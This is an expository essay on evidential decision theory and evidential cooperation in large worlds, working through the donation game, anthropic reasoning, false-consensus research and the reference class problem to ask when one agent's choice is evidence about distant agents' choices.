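# Three grounds for correlated decisions between distant agents: shared reference classes, evidence about population size, and similar source code

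## How a choice can be evidence about agents one cannot influence

In decision theory, two decisions are correlated when learning one of them changes how likely the other is. This can happen even between agents who can never affect each other. Suppose two people live in galaxies so far apart that no signal from one will ever reach the other. Each has resources to spare and must decide, once, whether to spend them on her own goals or on the other's, and each cares about what happens in both galaxies. If they think alike, each person's decision gives her evidence about what the other decides. This relation is called *evidential dependence*. The probability that another agent acts in a certain way depends on how one acts oneself, without any causal link between the two acts.

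A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm but does not cause it. A person's own choice can also be evidence of something it does not cause, though this is less familiar. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who in 1983 gave the name *superrationality* to cooperation based on such reasoning, compared the choice to arithmetic. A schoolchild works out the answer to 507 divided by 13 rather than picking one, and a child who gets 39 has good reason to expect that a careful child in another country, doing the same sum, will also get 39. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, extended Hofstadter's idea to agents scattered across a very large universe.

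### Evidential and causal decision theory

Two theories of rational choice differ on whether such evidence should count in a decision. Under both, one should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, but the theories use different probabilities. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome given that one performs the act. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) considers only the act's causal consequences, so it holds fixed the probability of everything the act cannot cause. The two theories mostly agree in everyday choices, because an act is usually evidence only for the things it causes.

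They come apart in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. Suppose that each player can either send $10 to the other (cooperate) or take $1 for herself (defect), and that each wants money only for herself. The players decide once, in separate rooms, and your payoffs are these:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $10 | $0 |
| **You defect** | $11 | $1 |

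In either column, defecting pays $1 more. A causal reasoner who gives probability *p* to the copy's cooperation expects 10*p* dollars from cooperating and 10*p* + 1 from defecting, so she defects whatever *p* is. An evidential reasoner uses a different probability for each row, because her choice is evidence about the copy's. Oesterheld points out that if the copy is exact, its circumstances are identical and both players decide deterministically, there is no possible world in which the two decide differently. Only the top left and bottom right cells are then possible, so she cooperates and gets $10 instead of $1. The evidential argument can also hold without certainty. Against a near-copy who cooperates with probability 0.8 if you cooperate and 0.3 if you defect, cooperating has an expected value of $8 and defecting $4.

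A defender of CDT can accept all of this and still defect. She will argue that she cannot influence the process that produces the copy's decision, and that defecting earns her an extra dollar whatever the copy does. Many philosophers agree with her. The best-known test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both the box and a small visible prize. A reliable predictor has put a large prize in the box only if it predicted that the player would take the box alone. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30 percent favoured taking both, as CDT recommends, and about 20 percent favoured taking only the closed box.

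A causal reasoner may still want to become a cooperator if she can arrange it early enough. Oesterheld imagines a player who learns that someone will copy her overnight and that she will play against the copies the next day. CDT recommends that she bind herself to cooperate today, because doing so will shape all the copies. Once they exist, she can no longer influence them. This does not produce cooperation with agents in distant parts of the universe, since they do not descend from the future self of anyone here. Armstrong (2011) observes in *Anthropic decision theory* that causal reasoners will cooperate with nobody in such cases, while two evidential reasoners could cooperate if they thought they would likely reach the same decision.

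Critics of EDT object that correlation is a bad guide to action when an act and an outcome merely share a cause. Oesterheld discusses an example from the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a gene makes people prone both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, while the gum gives some protection against the abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89 percent of those who chew die, against 99 percent of those who don't. Among people without the gene, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Chewing lowers the risk of death in both groups, but most chewers carry the gene, so chewing is evidence that one carries it, and EDT seems to rule it out.

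One reply is that someone who has read the study and reasons from it decides on grounds that have little to do with any craving the gene produces, so her decision is little or no evidence of whether she carries it. How much this helps depends on how the gene affects people's decisions. Oesterheld also replies that similar ways of deciding are linked by logic, which is different from being linked by a shared cause such as a gene. On his view, if a procedure leads to cooperation in one place, it does so wherever it runs under the same conditions. This difference does little for EDT as it stands, because a conditional probability doesn't show where the correlation came from. It matters more for theories that count some correlations and ignore others, such as functional decision theory. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, an introductory FAQ, explains that what counts in functional decision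 theory is whether there is a logical connection between oneself and the other agent.

### The donation game and its threshold

With more than two players, even a weak dependence between their decisions can be enough. Oesterheld adapts the *donation game* from Hofstadter. Each of 20 players either gives $2 to every other player (cooperates) or takes $5 (defects). They cannot communicate, and each cares only about her own balance. Each reads in her invitation that the players think about such problems in similar ways. A player's choice affects the others' balances but not their decisions.

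If everybody defects, each player gets $5. If everybody cooperates, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. A player does best by defecting while all the others cooperate, which brings $43, and worst by cooperating alone, which brings nothing. Defecting is worth $5 more whatever the others do, so under CDT every player should defect, and each ends up with $5.

For an evidential reasoner the answer depends on how much her own choice changes what she expects of the others. Let *p* be the probability that another player cooperates given that she cooperates, and *q* the probability that the other cooperates given that she defects. Her expected payoffs are

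- from cooperating: 19 × $2 × *p* = $38*p*
- from defecting: $5 + 19 × $2 × *q* = $5 + $38*q*

An evidential reasoner cooperates if 38*p* is greater than 5 + 38*q*, that is, if 38(*p* − *q*) is greater than 5. The difference *p* − *q* is the *dependence*, *d*, so the reasoner cooperates if *d* exceeds about 0.13. The other 19 players need not decide independently of one another, since expected values add up either way. If the dependence is stronger for some players than for others, *d* is the average over all 19.

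Three exact copies of you among the 19 other players are enough to pass the threshold of 0.13, even if the decisions of the rest have nothing to do with yours. The average dependence is then 3/19, or about 0.16, and you should cooperate. With only two copies it is 2/19, or about 0.11, and you should defect. The payoffs give the same result, since three copies who cooperate bring you $6, which is more than the $5 you give up.

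The threshold also falls as the number of players grows, as long as each cooperator still gives $2 to everyone. With *n* others it is 5/(2*n*). With one or two others the threshold is above 1, so no dependence is strong enough, because *d* cannot be greater than 1. With three others *d* must exceed 0.83, and with a thousand it need only exceed 0.0025.

Knowledge about the other players can remove the dependence between your choice and theirs. In one of Oesterheld's variants, a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting replies tells you that 18 of the others will defect and one will cooperate. If you trust him, your own choice gives you almost no further evidence about theirs. You expect $2 from cooperating and $7 from defecting, so EDT now agrees with CDT. Oesterheld summarizes this as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". The value of *d* therefore depends on what the player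 already knows, and two players who think alike but have different information can have different values of *d*.

### Why the size of the universe matters

People on Earth rarely meet the conditions of the donation game. They usually know a lot about the people they deal with, and they can talk, sign contracts and retaliate, so their own choices give them little further evidence about what others will do. Oesterheld says that even if he received a letter of this kind, he would not think his decision determined the others' with near certainty.

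We know almost nothing about what agents far beyond the reach of our telescopes decide, but if the universe is large enough, there are a great many of them. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 percent of them have no correlation with us on whether to cooperate. If a billion remain, and our cooperating makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we should expect 10 million more cooperators when we cooperate than when we do not. He distinguishes this from a bet on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. The gain is the sum of very many small effects, so it is close to certain as long as the distant agents decide mostly independently of one another. If none of their decisions are correlated with ours, however, the expected gain is zero no matter how many agents there are.

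*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL) is the proposal to act on this reasoning by benefiting the values of distant similar agents, because doing so is evidence that they benefit one's own. Oesterheld first called it multiverse-wide superrationality. He imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can produce one more unit of value by her own values, or 100 units for distant agents who care about other things, such as art or knowledge. Elsewhere, an art lover may face the reverse choice in a world full of interesting things and neglected misery. If the two reason alike, each has evidential grounds to help the other's cause, and both gain. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) compares the position of humans to that of two artificial agents with identical source code who play a prisoner's dilemma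 without any contact.

### Similarity and prediction

Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* distinguishes two ways for agents to cooperate without causal contact. Alice may cooperate because she thinks she and Bob are similar, so that her cooperating makes it more likely that he cooperates too. Or she may cooperate because she thinks Bob is predicting her, will infer that she cooperated, and will respond in kind.

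Bob can predict Alice without being similar to her. He could be a very different sort of agent who is good at forecasting her choices and has a policy of rewarding cooperators. A reader commenting on Treutlein's *Request for input on multiverse-wide superrationality* (2018) pointed to work by LaVictoire and colleagues on programs that can inspect each other's code. In that work, programs with completely different implementations can cooperate, provided that each follows some version of the rule "I cooperate if I can show that you will cooperate with me". Agents can also be similar without predicting each other, as when two copies in separate rooms may know nothing about each other except that they are copies.

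To study similarity alone, Finnveden assumes that Bob observes nothing correlated with Alice's action, apart from his own choice and its effects. Finnveden then measures Alice's dependence on Bob as the probability that Bob takes the corresponding action given that Alice takes hers, minus the probability that he takes it given that she does something else. In the donation game, this difference is *d*.

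Treutlein doubts that the line is sharp. He describes acausal trade as the general case, in which agents reach and enforce a bargain by simulating one another, and ECL as the special case in which similar decision procedures replace simulation. But to know what a similar, non-identical agent would do, an agent has to work out the other's reasoning while the other is trying to work out hers. She therefore forms her beliefs about the other and her own decision together. Exact copies avoid this problem because each needs to know only that the other will do whatever it does. The less alike two agents are, the more an estimate of *d* resembles a prediction.

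### Reasoning from one's place among observers

Some arguments for dependence between distant agents draw on anthropic reasoning, the study of what one can infer from one's own existence and position among observers. The field has two competing principles, and a coin toss shows how they differ.

Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight. On heads, one person wakes up in a sealed room. On tails, ten people wake up, each in a room that looks the same from inside. You wake up in such a room. How probable is it that the coin landed heads?

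The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) is the principle that you should reason as if you were a random member of the reference class within whichever world is actual. The *reference class* is the set of agents of which you treat yourself as a typical or randomly drawn member. If it consists of the people in the rooms, then you were certain to wake up in a room whether the coin landed heads or tails, so waking up there tells you nothing about the coin, and the probability of heads remains 1/2. The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) adds that you should weight each possible world by the number of agents in it who could be you. The tails world contains ten such agents and the heads world one, so the probability of heads is 1/11.

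Now suppose you find out that your room is number 1, which is in use whether the coin lands heads or tails. Under SSA, you were certain to be in room 1 if the coin landed heads and had a one in ten chance of being there if it landed tails, so the probability of heads rises to 10/11. Under SIA, the probability of heads rises from 1/11 to 1/2.

Results under SSA also depend on who belongs to the reference class. If 90 people watch from outside, whichever way the coin lands, and count as members, a random member is in a sealed room with probability 1/91 on heads and 10/100 on tails. When you wake up in a room, but before you learn its number, you should then give heads a probability of about 0.10 instead of 0.5. Under SIA the answer stays at 1/11, because the people outside know they are outside and none of them could be you.

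### Three grounds for dependence

Writers have suggested, in papers and forum discussions, several things that could make *d* greater than zero for an agent one will never meet. There is no agreed scheme for classifying these suggestions, but most fit under one of three headings.

- **Shared reference class.** If one is a typical member of some group of agents, one's own decision is a sample of what the group decides.
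- **Population size.** If a certain choice fits better with a world of many agents than with a world of few, then making that choice is evidence about how many agents there are.
- **Similar source code.** If two agents carry out the same or related computations, the output of one constrains the output of the other, a relation known as *logical dependence*.

The three grounds overlap, and the term "reference class" has two meanings. In the self-sampling assumption (SSA), it means the group of agents from which one should reason as if randomly drawn. In discussions of cooperation, it can mean the agents who decide as one does. A participant in the LessWrong forum thread *Decision theory with f-ed up reference classes* uses the second meaning, writing that the class "just tells you whose decisions should be linked". Getting from the first meaning to the second requires an argument, because members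 of a group from which one could have been randomly drawn may still decide in unrelated ways.

Much of the work on ECL assumes some dependence between distant agents' decisions and asks what follows from it. Treutlein studies which bargain distant cooperators should settle on, and states at the outset that he will not address the nature of the dependence or how one could tell whether two agents' decisions are dependent. He lists both as open problems, along with the question of which reference class is relevant. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, still describes the agents in question as those who decide "similarly" to oneself, "in some sense". He also thinks it plausible that agents correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who do not. ECL would then recommend little, since agents with the same values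 have less to gain from a trade.

Treutlein describes the human case as especially difficult. Two programs can be compared line by line, and if they are identical and receive the same input, their outputs must agree. Humans have no source code that anyone could compare with a distant agent's, so a person who wants to know whether her *d* is above 0.13, or above zero, has to estimate it another way.

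## Shared reference classes: one's own choice as a sample

One way to estimate *d* is to treat one's own choice as a sample. Suppose you belong to a large class of people who all face the donation game, and nobody knows what share of them cooperates. If you cooperate, you have seen one member of the class cooperate and should raise your estimate of the share; if you defect, you should lower it. The other 19 players come from the same class, so your expectations of them rise or fall with the estimate.

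This argument relies partly on the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class. If 70 percent of the class cooperate, a random member has a 70 percent chance of being a cooperator, so your own cooperation is evidence for a high cooperation rate over a low one. The argument also requires uncertainty about the rate. If you already know that it is 70 percent, your own choice is no evidence about anyone else's, even though you are still a random member.

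### A class with an unknown cooperation rate

To quantify this, assume that the members of the class are *exchangeable*. This means that before you learn anyone's choice, the probability you assign to a pattern of choices depends only on how many members cooperate, not on which ones. De Finetti's theorem shows that in an infinite class, exchangeable choices behave as if there were an unknown cooperation rate θ and each member cooperated independently with probability θ.

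You also need an opinion about θ. A convenient way to express one is the *Beta(a, b) distribution*, whose density at θ is proportional to θ^(*a*−1) × (1−θ)^(*b*−1). Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the sum *a* + *b* measures how firmly you hold the opinion. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Updating is simple, because each cooperator you observe adds 1 to *a* and each defector adds 1 to *b*. Your own choice counts as one observation, so the probability that another member cooperates is

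- (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1) if you cooperate
- *a*/(*a* + *b* + 1) if you defect

The difference is *d* = 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). With a uniform prior, the two probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, so *d* is 1/3. In the donation game, you expect $25.33 from cooperating and $17.67 from defecting, so an evidential reasoner cooperates.

The expected rate *a*/(*a* + *b*) doesn't appear in the formula for *d*. Someone with the prior Beta(0.2, 1.8) expects only 10 percent of the class to cooperate, but her *d* is also 1/3. She gives another player a probability of 0.40 of cooperating if she cooperates and 0.07 if she defects. A pessimist can therefore have as much evidential reason to cooperate as an optimist if she is equally unsure.

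The same holds for priors of other shapes. In general, *d* is the variance of θ divided by μ(1 − μ), where μ is the mean of θ. It is 0 when you know the rate, and 1 when you are sure that everybody in the class does the same thing but don't know which. Because a variance is never negative, *d* can't be negative in an unlimited class, but it can be slightly negative in a small group. If you knew that exactly 10 of the 20 players would cooperate, your cooperating would leave 9 cooperators among the others and your defecting would leave 10, so *d* would be −1/19. Oesterheld considers the worry that distant agents might be negatively correlated with us, and shows that the average covariance between pairs of decisions among *n* agents can be as high as 1/4 but can't fall below −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is close to zero when *n* is large.

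### Why knowledge about others weakens the dependence

Suppose now that you have watched *m* other members of the class make the same choice, and that *k* of them cooperated. Your opinion is then Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *m* − *k*), and the dependence becomes

*d* = 1/(*a* + *b* + *m* + 1)

Let the *m* people be players in earlier games, so that you still face 19 opponents whose choices you don't know. With a uniform prior, the results are these:

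| Members observed | *d* | Expected gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | $7.67 |
| 4 | 1/7 | $0.43 |
| 5 | 1/8 | −$0.25 |
| 20 | 1/23 | −$3.35 |

Defecting becomes the better choice once you have seen five people choose, whatever they chose. If all five cooperated, you expect $33.25 from cooperating and $33.50 from defecting. If all five defected, you expect $9.50 from cooperating and $9.75 from defecting. When the people you have seen are playing in your own game, the switch comes sooner, because your choice gives you no evidence about choices you already know. You should then cooperate after seeing three of them choose and defect after seeing four.

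This is an exact version of Oesterheld's remark that lack of knowledge is evidential power. The postal worker's forecast has the effect of a very large *m*. Oesterheld adds that the forecast harms the group. Each player does better by using it, but because the postal worker tells everyone, nearly everyone defects, and all of them end up poorer than if they had heard nothing. He favours *updatelessness*, which means doing what one would have committed to before the information arrived. In the model, a commitment made before any observations has a dependence of 1/3, while the same choice made after five observations has a dependence of 1/8, which is the figure ordinary EDT uses.

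Knowing more about the class weakens the case for cooperating, but having more opponents can offset this. If there are a thousand others in the game, and each receives $2 from every cooperator, an evidential reasoner with a uniform prior should still cooperate after observing 396 members of the class.

### Hofstadter's twenty players

Hofstadter asked 20 friends and colleagues to play a game of this type for his 1983 column in *Scientific American*. He hoped all of them would cooperate and expected most of them to. Fourteen defected and six cooperated.

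The reasons they gave, some of which Oesterheld quotes, had little to do with superrationality. The philosopher Daniel Dennett cooperated because he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Charles Brenner cooperated because he did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Chris Morgan cooperated because of a coin toss. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the problem and then defected, reasoning that his choice would not affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed.

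Scott Buresh came closest to the sampling argument. He assumed that the others were thinking the same way he was, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and accurately estimated that six or seven of the 20 would cooperate. He then worked out that, with that many cooperators, he would earn about three times as much by defecting, and defected. He had used his inclination as a sample but not his final choice, so in his calculation the number of other cooperators was the same whichever way he chose.

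Hofstadter's result is only weak evidence about the size of *d*. Choices in this group were not perfectly dependent, or they would have been unanimous. But one group gives only one cooperation rate, and a person with a uniform prior should have thought every number of cooperators from 0 to 20 equally likely.

### The false consensus effect

Psychologists have studied the sampling argument under another name. In *The “False Consensus Effect”*, Ross, Greene and House reported four studies in which people took their own responses to be relatively common. In the best-known one, an experimenter asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board with a message such as "Repent". Those who agreed estimated that more students would agree than those who refused did. Ross and colleagues regarded this as a bias. The two groups were estimating the same number, so at least one had to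 be wrong.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied in 1989 that wrong estimates need not come from bad reasoning. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, illustrate his argument with an urn of 100 chips, each red or blue, in which every mixture is equally likely. The probability that the next chip is blue is 0.5 before any draw, 0.67 after one blue chip, 0.75 after two and 0.8 after three. These values follow the rule (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for *k* blue chips in *n* draws, which is the exchangeable model with a uniform prior. A student who agrees to wear the board is like someone who has drawn one blue chip, and a student who refuses is like someone who has drawn a red one, so their estimates should differ by about 33 percentage points. Dawes also argued that nobody can dismiss a sample of one without dismissing larger samples too, because if the first observation counts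 for nothing, the next one is again a first observation.

Vanberg, in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, reaches the same conclusion without an urn. In his model there are two equally likely states of the world, and each person gets a private signal that matches the true state with probability *p*. The signal could be a taste or a view about what is fair, and it determines what the person does. Two people then act alike with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which makes *d* equal to (2*p* − 1)². If *p* is 0.8, *d* is 0.36. In the donation game, *p* must exceed about 0.68 for cooperation to have the higher expected payoff. Vanberg argues that people with unusual tastes should learn not to rely on them as a guide to others in situations they have met repeatedly, but that in a new situation even someone in a minority has reason to start from her own reaction.

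Krueger and Clement ran three experiments to test how closely people follow these rules. In the first, 122 students said whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire and then estimated how many people in the general population would agree with each. Their estimates had a weak correlation of 0.07 with the true percentages, which fell to 0.01 once the researchers controlled for the students' own answers. The students' own answers therefore carried some information, which is to be expected, since most people are by definition in the majority on most questions. The students also relied on their own answers too much, even when the researchers warned them about the bias or showed them the true figure after each estimate.

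In another experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated how many people had agreed to wear the board. Those who would have agreed themselves gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who would not. The researchers then asked them to suppose that they had met one participant who had agreed, then three, and finally 20. By the rule for a uniform prior, the gap between the two groups should have shrunk from 33 points to about 4, but it was still about 15 points at the end. Another 97 students did the urn version, and three quarters of them left their estimate at 50 percent after drawing a blue chip. People thus tend to ignore a single chip but give too much weight to their own choice, so it is doubtful that they are doing Dawes's calculation.

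These results support the claim that one's own response is evidence about others, but they also give reason to distrust the feeling that others will do as one does. Someone whose sense of *d* stayed at 0.15 after she learned about 20 other people would keep cooperating in the donation game, even though, under the model, *d* is 0.04 and she should defect.

### Social projection in games

Some psychologists think many people cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas because they expect others to act as they do, a tendency called *social projection*. In *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Krueger, Ullrich and Chen (2016) reason that a player who expects most people to choose as she does can foresee only mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and she prefers mutual cooperation. In experiments reported in *Perceptions of Self and Other in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, players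 who projected their own attitudes onto others more strongly were more likely to cooperate. According to *Social Projection as a Source of Cooperation*, the theory also correctly predicts that cooperation varies with the payoffs, as it should if players weigh how strongly they expect others to match their choice against what they give up by cooperating.

However, cooperating and expecting cooperation may be correlated because players' expectations influence their choices, rather than because players project their choices onto others. Rubinstein and Salant (2016), in *Isn't everyone like me?*, had 184 people play a prisoner's dilemma and then rank its four outcomes. About 36 percent ranked mutual cooperation first, above defecting against a cooperator. Such players want to cooperate if they expect the other player to.

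Rubinstein and Salant therefore designed a game in which the two explanations make opposite predictions. Option A pays $30 for certain. Option B pays $70 if the other player picks A and nothing if the other player picks B. The more a self-interested player expects her opponent to pick A, the more reason she has to pick B. If people form expectations first and respond to them, those who pick A should expect A less than those who pick B do. The researchers used the rankings to identify 408 players who cared mainly about their own payoff. Among those who chose before stating their beliefs, people who picked A thought on average that 60 percent of players would pick A, while people who picked B thought that 46 percent would. Among those who stated their beliefs first, the averages were 59 and 51 percent.

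This is good evidence that people project in strategic games. If the two groups differed only in what they chose, the gaps would amount to a perceived dependence of 0.14 and 0.08, which lie on either side of the donation game's threshold. But the groups may have differed in other ways, and people who expect others to choose as they do need not be acting on that expectation. In this game, the players who picked A chose against their own forecast, since at 60 percent the average return from B is $42. Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 1,000 people in a *volunteer's dilemma*, in which one volunteer is enough and each player does best by choosing the opposite of the other. Players still expected the other to choose as they did.

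An experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky comes closer to testing whether projection affects choices. *Social projection and a quantum approach for behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Busemeyer and Pothos, 2012) reports the results. Players defected 97 percent of the time when they knew that the other player had defected, 84 percent when they knew that the other had cooperated, and only 63 percent when they did not know. A player who would defect in either case seems to have no reason to cooperate when she doesn't know which case she is in. An evidential reasoner does have a reason, because her choice is evidence about the other player's until she learns what the other chose. Oesterheld counts the result as some support for the view that people reason evidentially. He notes that reputation or kindness would not explain it well, since a kind player should return a favour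 she knows about, but also that the usual explanation is irrationality.

Berger (2018), however, in *Co-action equilibrium fails to predict choices in mixed-strategy settings*, tested a formal version of the projection theory in a simple two-option game and found no sign of projection. Oesterheld leans towards thinking that people have no strong intuitions of this kind in everyday life. He infers from this that those who do take evidential reasons seriously are not strongly correlated with the average person.

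### Is a deliberate choice a random draw?

Unlike the colour of a chip drawn from an urn, a player's cooperation is her own decision. A player who cooperates in order to raise her estimate of the class may therefore seem to be choosing her own data. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* makes the related complaint that projection theory provides a psychological mechanism for cooperating but not necessarily a rational one.

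Exchangeability requires that, before you decide, nothing you know makes you more or less likely to cooperate than any other member of the class, but it doesn't require a random procedure. Voters deliberate too, and a pollster can still learn about the electorate from a few of them. If everyone in the class deliberates, your deliberation is part of what you are sampling. Krueger and colleagues stress that this involves no magical belief that one's choice influences the other player. A defender of CDT can accept all this and still defect, as in the game against a copy.

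A more serious difficulty is that you usually do know something special about yourself, namely why you are choosing as you are. Oesterheld's general rule is that if you take an action only because of some reason X, your action is no evidence about people who don't know or care about X. He imagines a donation game against 19 people who make fun of superrationality at every opportunity. If you cooperate for superrational reasons, you have no reason to expect them to cooperate too, even though all of you received the same letter. Morgan's coin toss is an extreme case. Its result, "cooperate", was no evidence about anyone else, although his decision to toss a coin may have been evidence that others would toss one too.

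The rule also prevents players from tailoring the evidence to suit themselves. Oesterheld's character Dennis wants everyone except himself to cooperate, and wonders whether he could make this the rational policy for everyone by adopting it. His reasons for favouring himself don't matter to the others, and another player, Dana, has reasons of the same form for favouring herself. If Dennis defects for such reasons, he should expect more defection from everyone who thinks the way he does.

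### Knowing one's own motives

The *tickle defence* extends this difficulty. The philosopher Ellery Eells proposed it in 1982 to defend EDT against medical examples like the one about chewing gum. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains it with a gene that causes both smoking and cancer, where smoking itself is harmless. If the gene works by producing a craving, or "tickle", a person who notices the craving already has all the evidence about the gene that her smoking could give her. The craving *screens off* smoking from cancer. Once she takes the craving into account, smoking no longer changes the probability of cancer, so EDT lets her smoke.

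In the donation game, the same defence can remove the case for cooperating. Suppose everyone feels a pull towards either cooperating or defecting and follows it 90 percent of the time, with the exceptions being slips that are independent of what anyone else does. The share of people who feel a pull towards cooperating is unknown, with a uniform prior. If you can't tell which way you feel pulled, *d* is 0.21 and you should cooperate. Now suppose you notice a pull towards cooperating. You then expect each of the others to cooperate with probability 0.63, but your act gives you no further evidence about them, so *d* falls to zero and defecting earns you $5 more.

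A defender of cooperation can answer that people who notice a pull still have to decide whether to follow it, and may reason about this in similar ways. This version of the model replaces the slips with an unknown rate at which people who feel drawn to cooperate do so. The rate again has a uniform prior, and it gives no evidence about people who feel the opposite pull. If you feel drawn to cooperate, you should expect two thirds of the others to feel the same. For each of them the dependence on your final choice is 1/3, so the average over all players is 2/9, or about 0.22, and you should cooperate after all. Noticing a motive removes the evidence your choice provides through that motive, but not the evidence it provides through later reasoning.

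The reply to the gum example, that a choice reasoned from the study is weak evidence about one's genes, relies on the same distinction. Oesterheld compares such a choice to wet grass, which is no longer evidence of rain once you know that a sprinkler has watered the lawn. (Oesterheld cites a 2014 book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed for a long discussion of this argument.) In the donation game, however, the players may have their reasoning in common, so a choice based on reasoning can be better evidence about the other players than one made on impulse.

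This answer fails if one treats the decision as already known. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested that in Newcomb's problem an agent should evaluate her options assuming she has decided on one of them. His test favours defection in the donation game. A player who assumes she has decided to cooperate, and who considers defecting at the last moment, will think the others' choices are linked to her decision and not to her last-moment change. She therefore expects $5 more from defecting, as does a player who assumes she has decided to defect. Vassend remarks that refined versions of EDT like Eells's and Jeffrey's in effect imitate CDT. To keep the case for cooperation, an evidential reasoner has to reject Jeffrey's test and hold that, while she is still deliberating, her conclusion is evidence she doesn't yet have.

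### Which class is the right one?

Every player belongs to many classes. She is a human being, perhaps a student, and perhaps someone who has read about superrationality. The evidence her choice provides depends on which of these classes she uses. Philosophers of probability call this the *reference class problem*. It is usually raised as an objection to the view that probabilities are frequencies, but Alan Hájek has argued that versions of the other main interpretations face it too, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief.

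The choice of reference class can make a large difference, as the following example shows. You are about to play the donation game, and you know how Hofstadter's 20 players chose. Of your 19 opponents, 10 have read about superrationality, as you have, and 3 of those 10 learned about it from the same teacher as you. Suppose your choice is no evidence about players outside the class you use. You have a uniform prior for each of the two wider classes. You use a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior for the teacher's pupils because you expect them to agree with one another more often.

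| Class | Members observed | Opponents in the class | *d* within the class | Average *d* over 19 opponents | Best choice under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who plays such games | 20 | 19 | 1/23 | 0.04 | Defect |
| Readers about superrationality | 0 | 10 | 1/3 | 0.18 | Cooperate |
| Pupils of the same teacher | 0 | 3 | 1/2 | 0.08 | Defect |

With the widest class, you know too much about the other members for your own choice to matter as evidence. Dependence is strongest in the class of pupils, but too few of your opponents belong to it. Cooperation is worthwhile only if you use the class in between, and the rules of the game don't specify that you should.

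In practice people do draw such lines. In earlier work that Krueger and Clement describe, people relied too heavily on their own answers when estimating those of the general population or their own gender, but not those of groups they didn't belong to. This finding doesn't establish whether people are right to stop projecting at that point.

Anthropic reasoning has no settled rule for choosing a reference class. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom examines what follows if one's reference class contains every intelligent observer, past, present and future. He finds some of the consequences so hard to accept that he prefers a theory in which the class can vary with the situation. That avoids the paradoxes, but a player then can't work out which class to use from SSA alone. The universal class would also suit the donation game poorly, since most of its members may never face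 this kind of choice.

A Bayesian can avoid picking a single class by adopting a prior in which all players have something in common, readers about superrationality have more in common, and pupils of one teacher have more still. She then calculates *d* for each opponent separately. This is better than choosing one row of the table, but the answer depends on how much of the variation she assigns to each level, and she has little to base this on if she has seen few people make the choice. Oesterheld compares the task to finding the maxim behind an act, as Kant's ethics requires, which nobody knows how to do precisely. He thinks that the question about correlations, unlike Kant's, probably has a correct answer. It would follow from a complete theory of decision and a theory of how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent. There is no agreed version of either theory.

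## Evidence about population size: what a choice says about how many agents there are

The players in the donation game know there are 20 of them. In a large universe, nobody knows how many agents face a given choice, and the number can matter in two ways. A large population raises the stakes, because more agents may decide as you do. Your choice may also be evidence about how large the population is. Only this evidence is a new ground for dependence between decisions, because higher stakes just multiply a dependence that must already exist on another ground.

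### How the stakes grow

In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues illustrate the effect on stakes with a version of Newcomb's problem. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a highly reliable predictor expected you to take box B alone, and nothing if she expected you to take both. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, because this saves one more life whatever is in box B. If the predictor is almost perfect, an evidential reasoner expects to save ten lives by taking box B alone and one by taking both, a difference of nine.

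Suppose that *N* agents across the universe, including you, face such boxes and all decide as you do. For an altruistic evidential reasoner, the difference grows to 9*N* lives. For a causal reasoner, it is still one life, because she affects only her own boxes. MacAskill and colleagues argue that someone who is unsure which theory is right should hedge, giving more weight to the theory on which more is at stake. If she gives EDT a probability of only 1 percent and counts a life the same under both theories, hedging favors taking one box when 0.01 × 9*N* exceeds 0.99, that is, when there are more than 11 agents.

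A critic can reject the hedging or the comparison of lives across theories. But even if the wager succeeds, it provides no evidence about population size, since *N* is the same whichever boxes you take.

### Two worlds of different size

A choice is evidence about population size only if it is more typical of a world of one size than of another. Suppose you consider two possible worlds equally likely before taking your own existence into account. The small world contains 10 cooperators and 10 defectors, and the large world contains 1,000 cooperators and 10 defectors. You are one of these people, but you don't know which.

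Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the number of people who could be you depends on your choice. If you cooperate, you could be any of 1,000 people in the large world or any of 10 in the small one, so the large world has a probability of 1,000/1,010, or 0.99. If you defect, you could be any of 10 people in either world, so the large world's probability is 0.50.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with everyone in the reference class, a random member cooperates with probability 0.99 in the large world and 0.50 in the small one. If you cooperate, the probability of the large world is 0.99/(0.99 + 0.50), or 0.66. If you defect, it is 0.0099/(0.0099 + 0.50), or 0.02.

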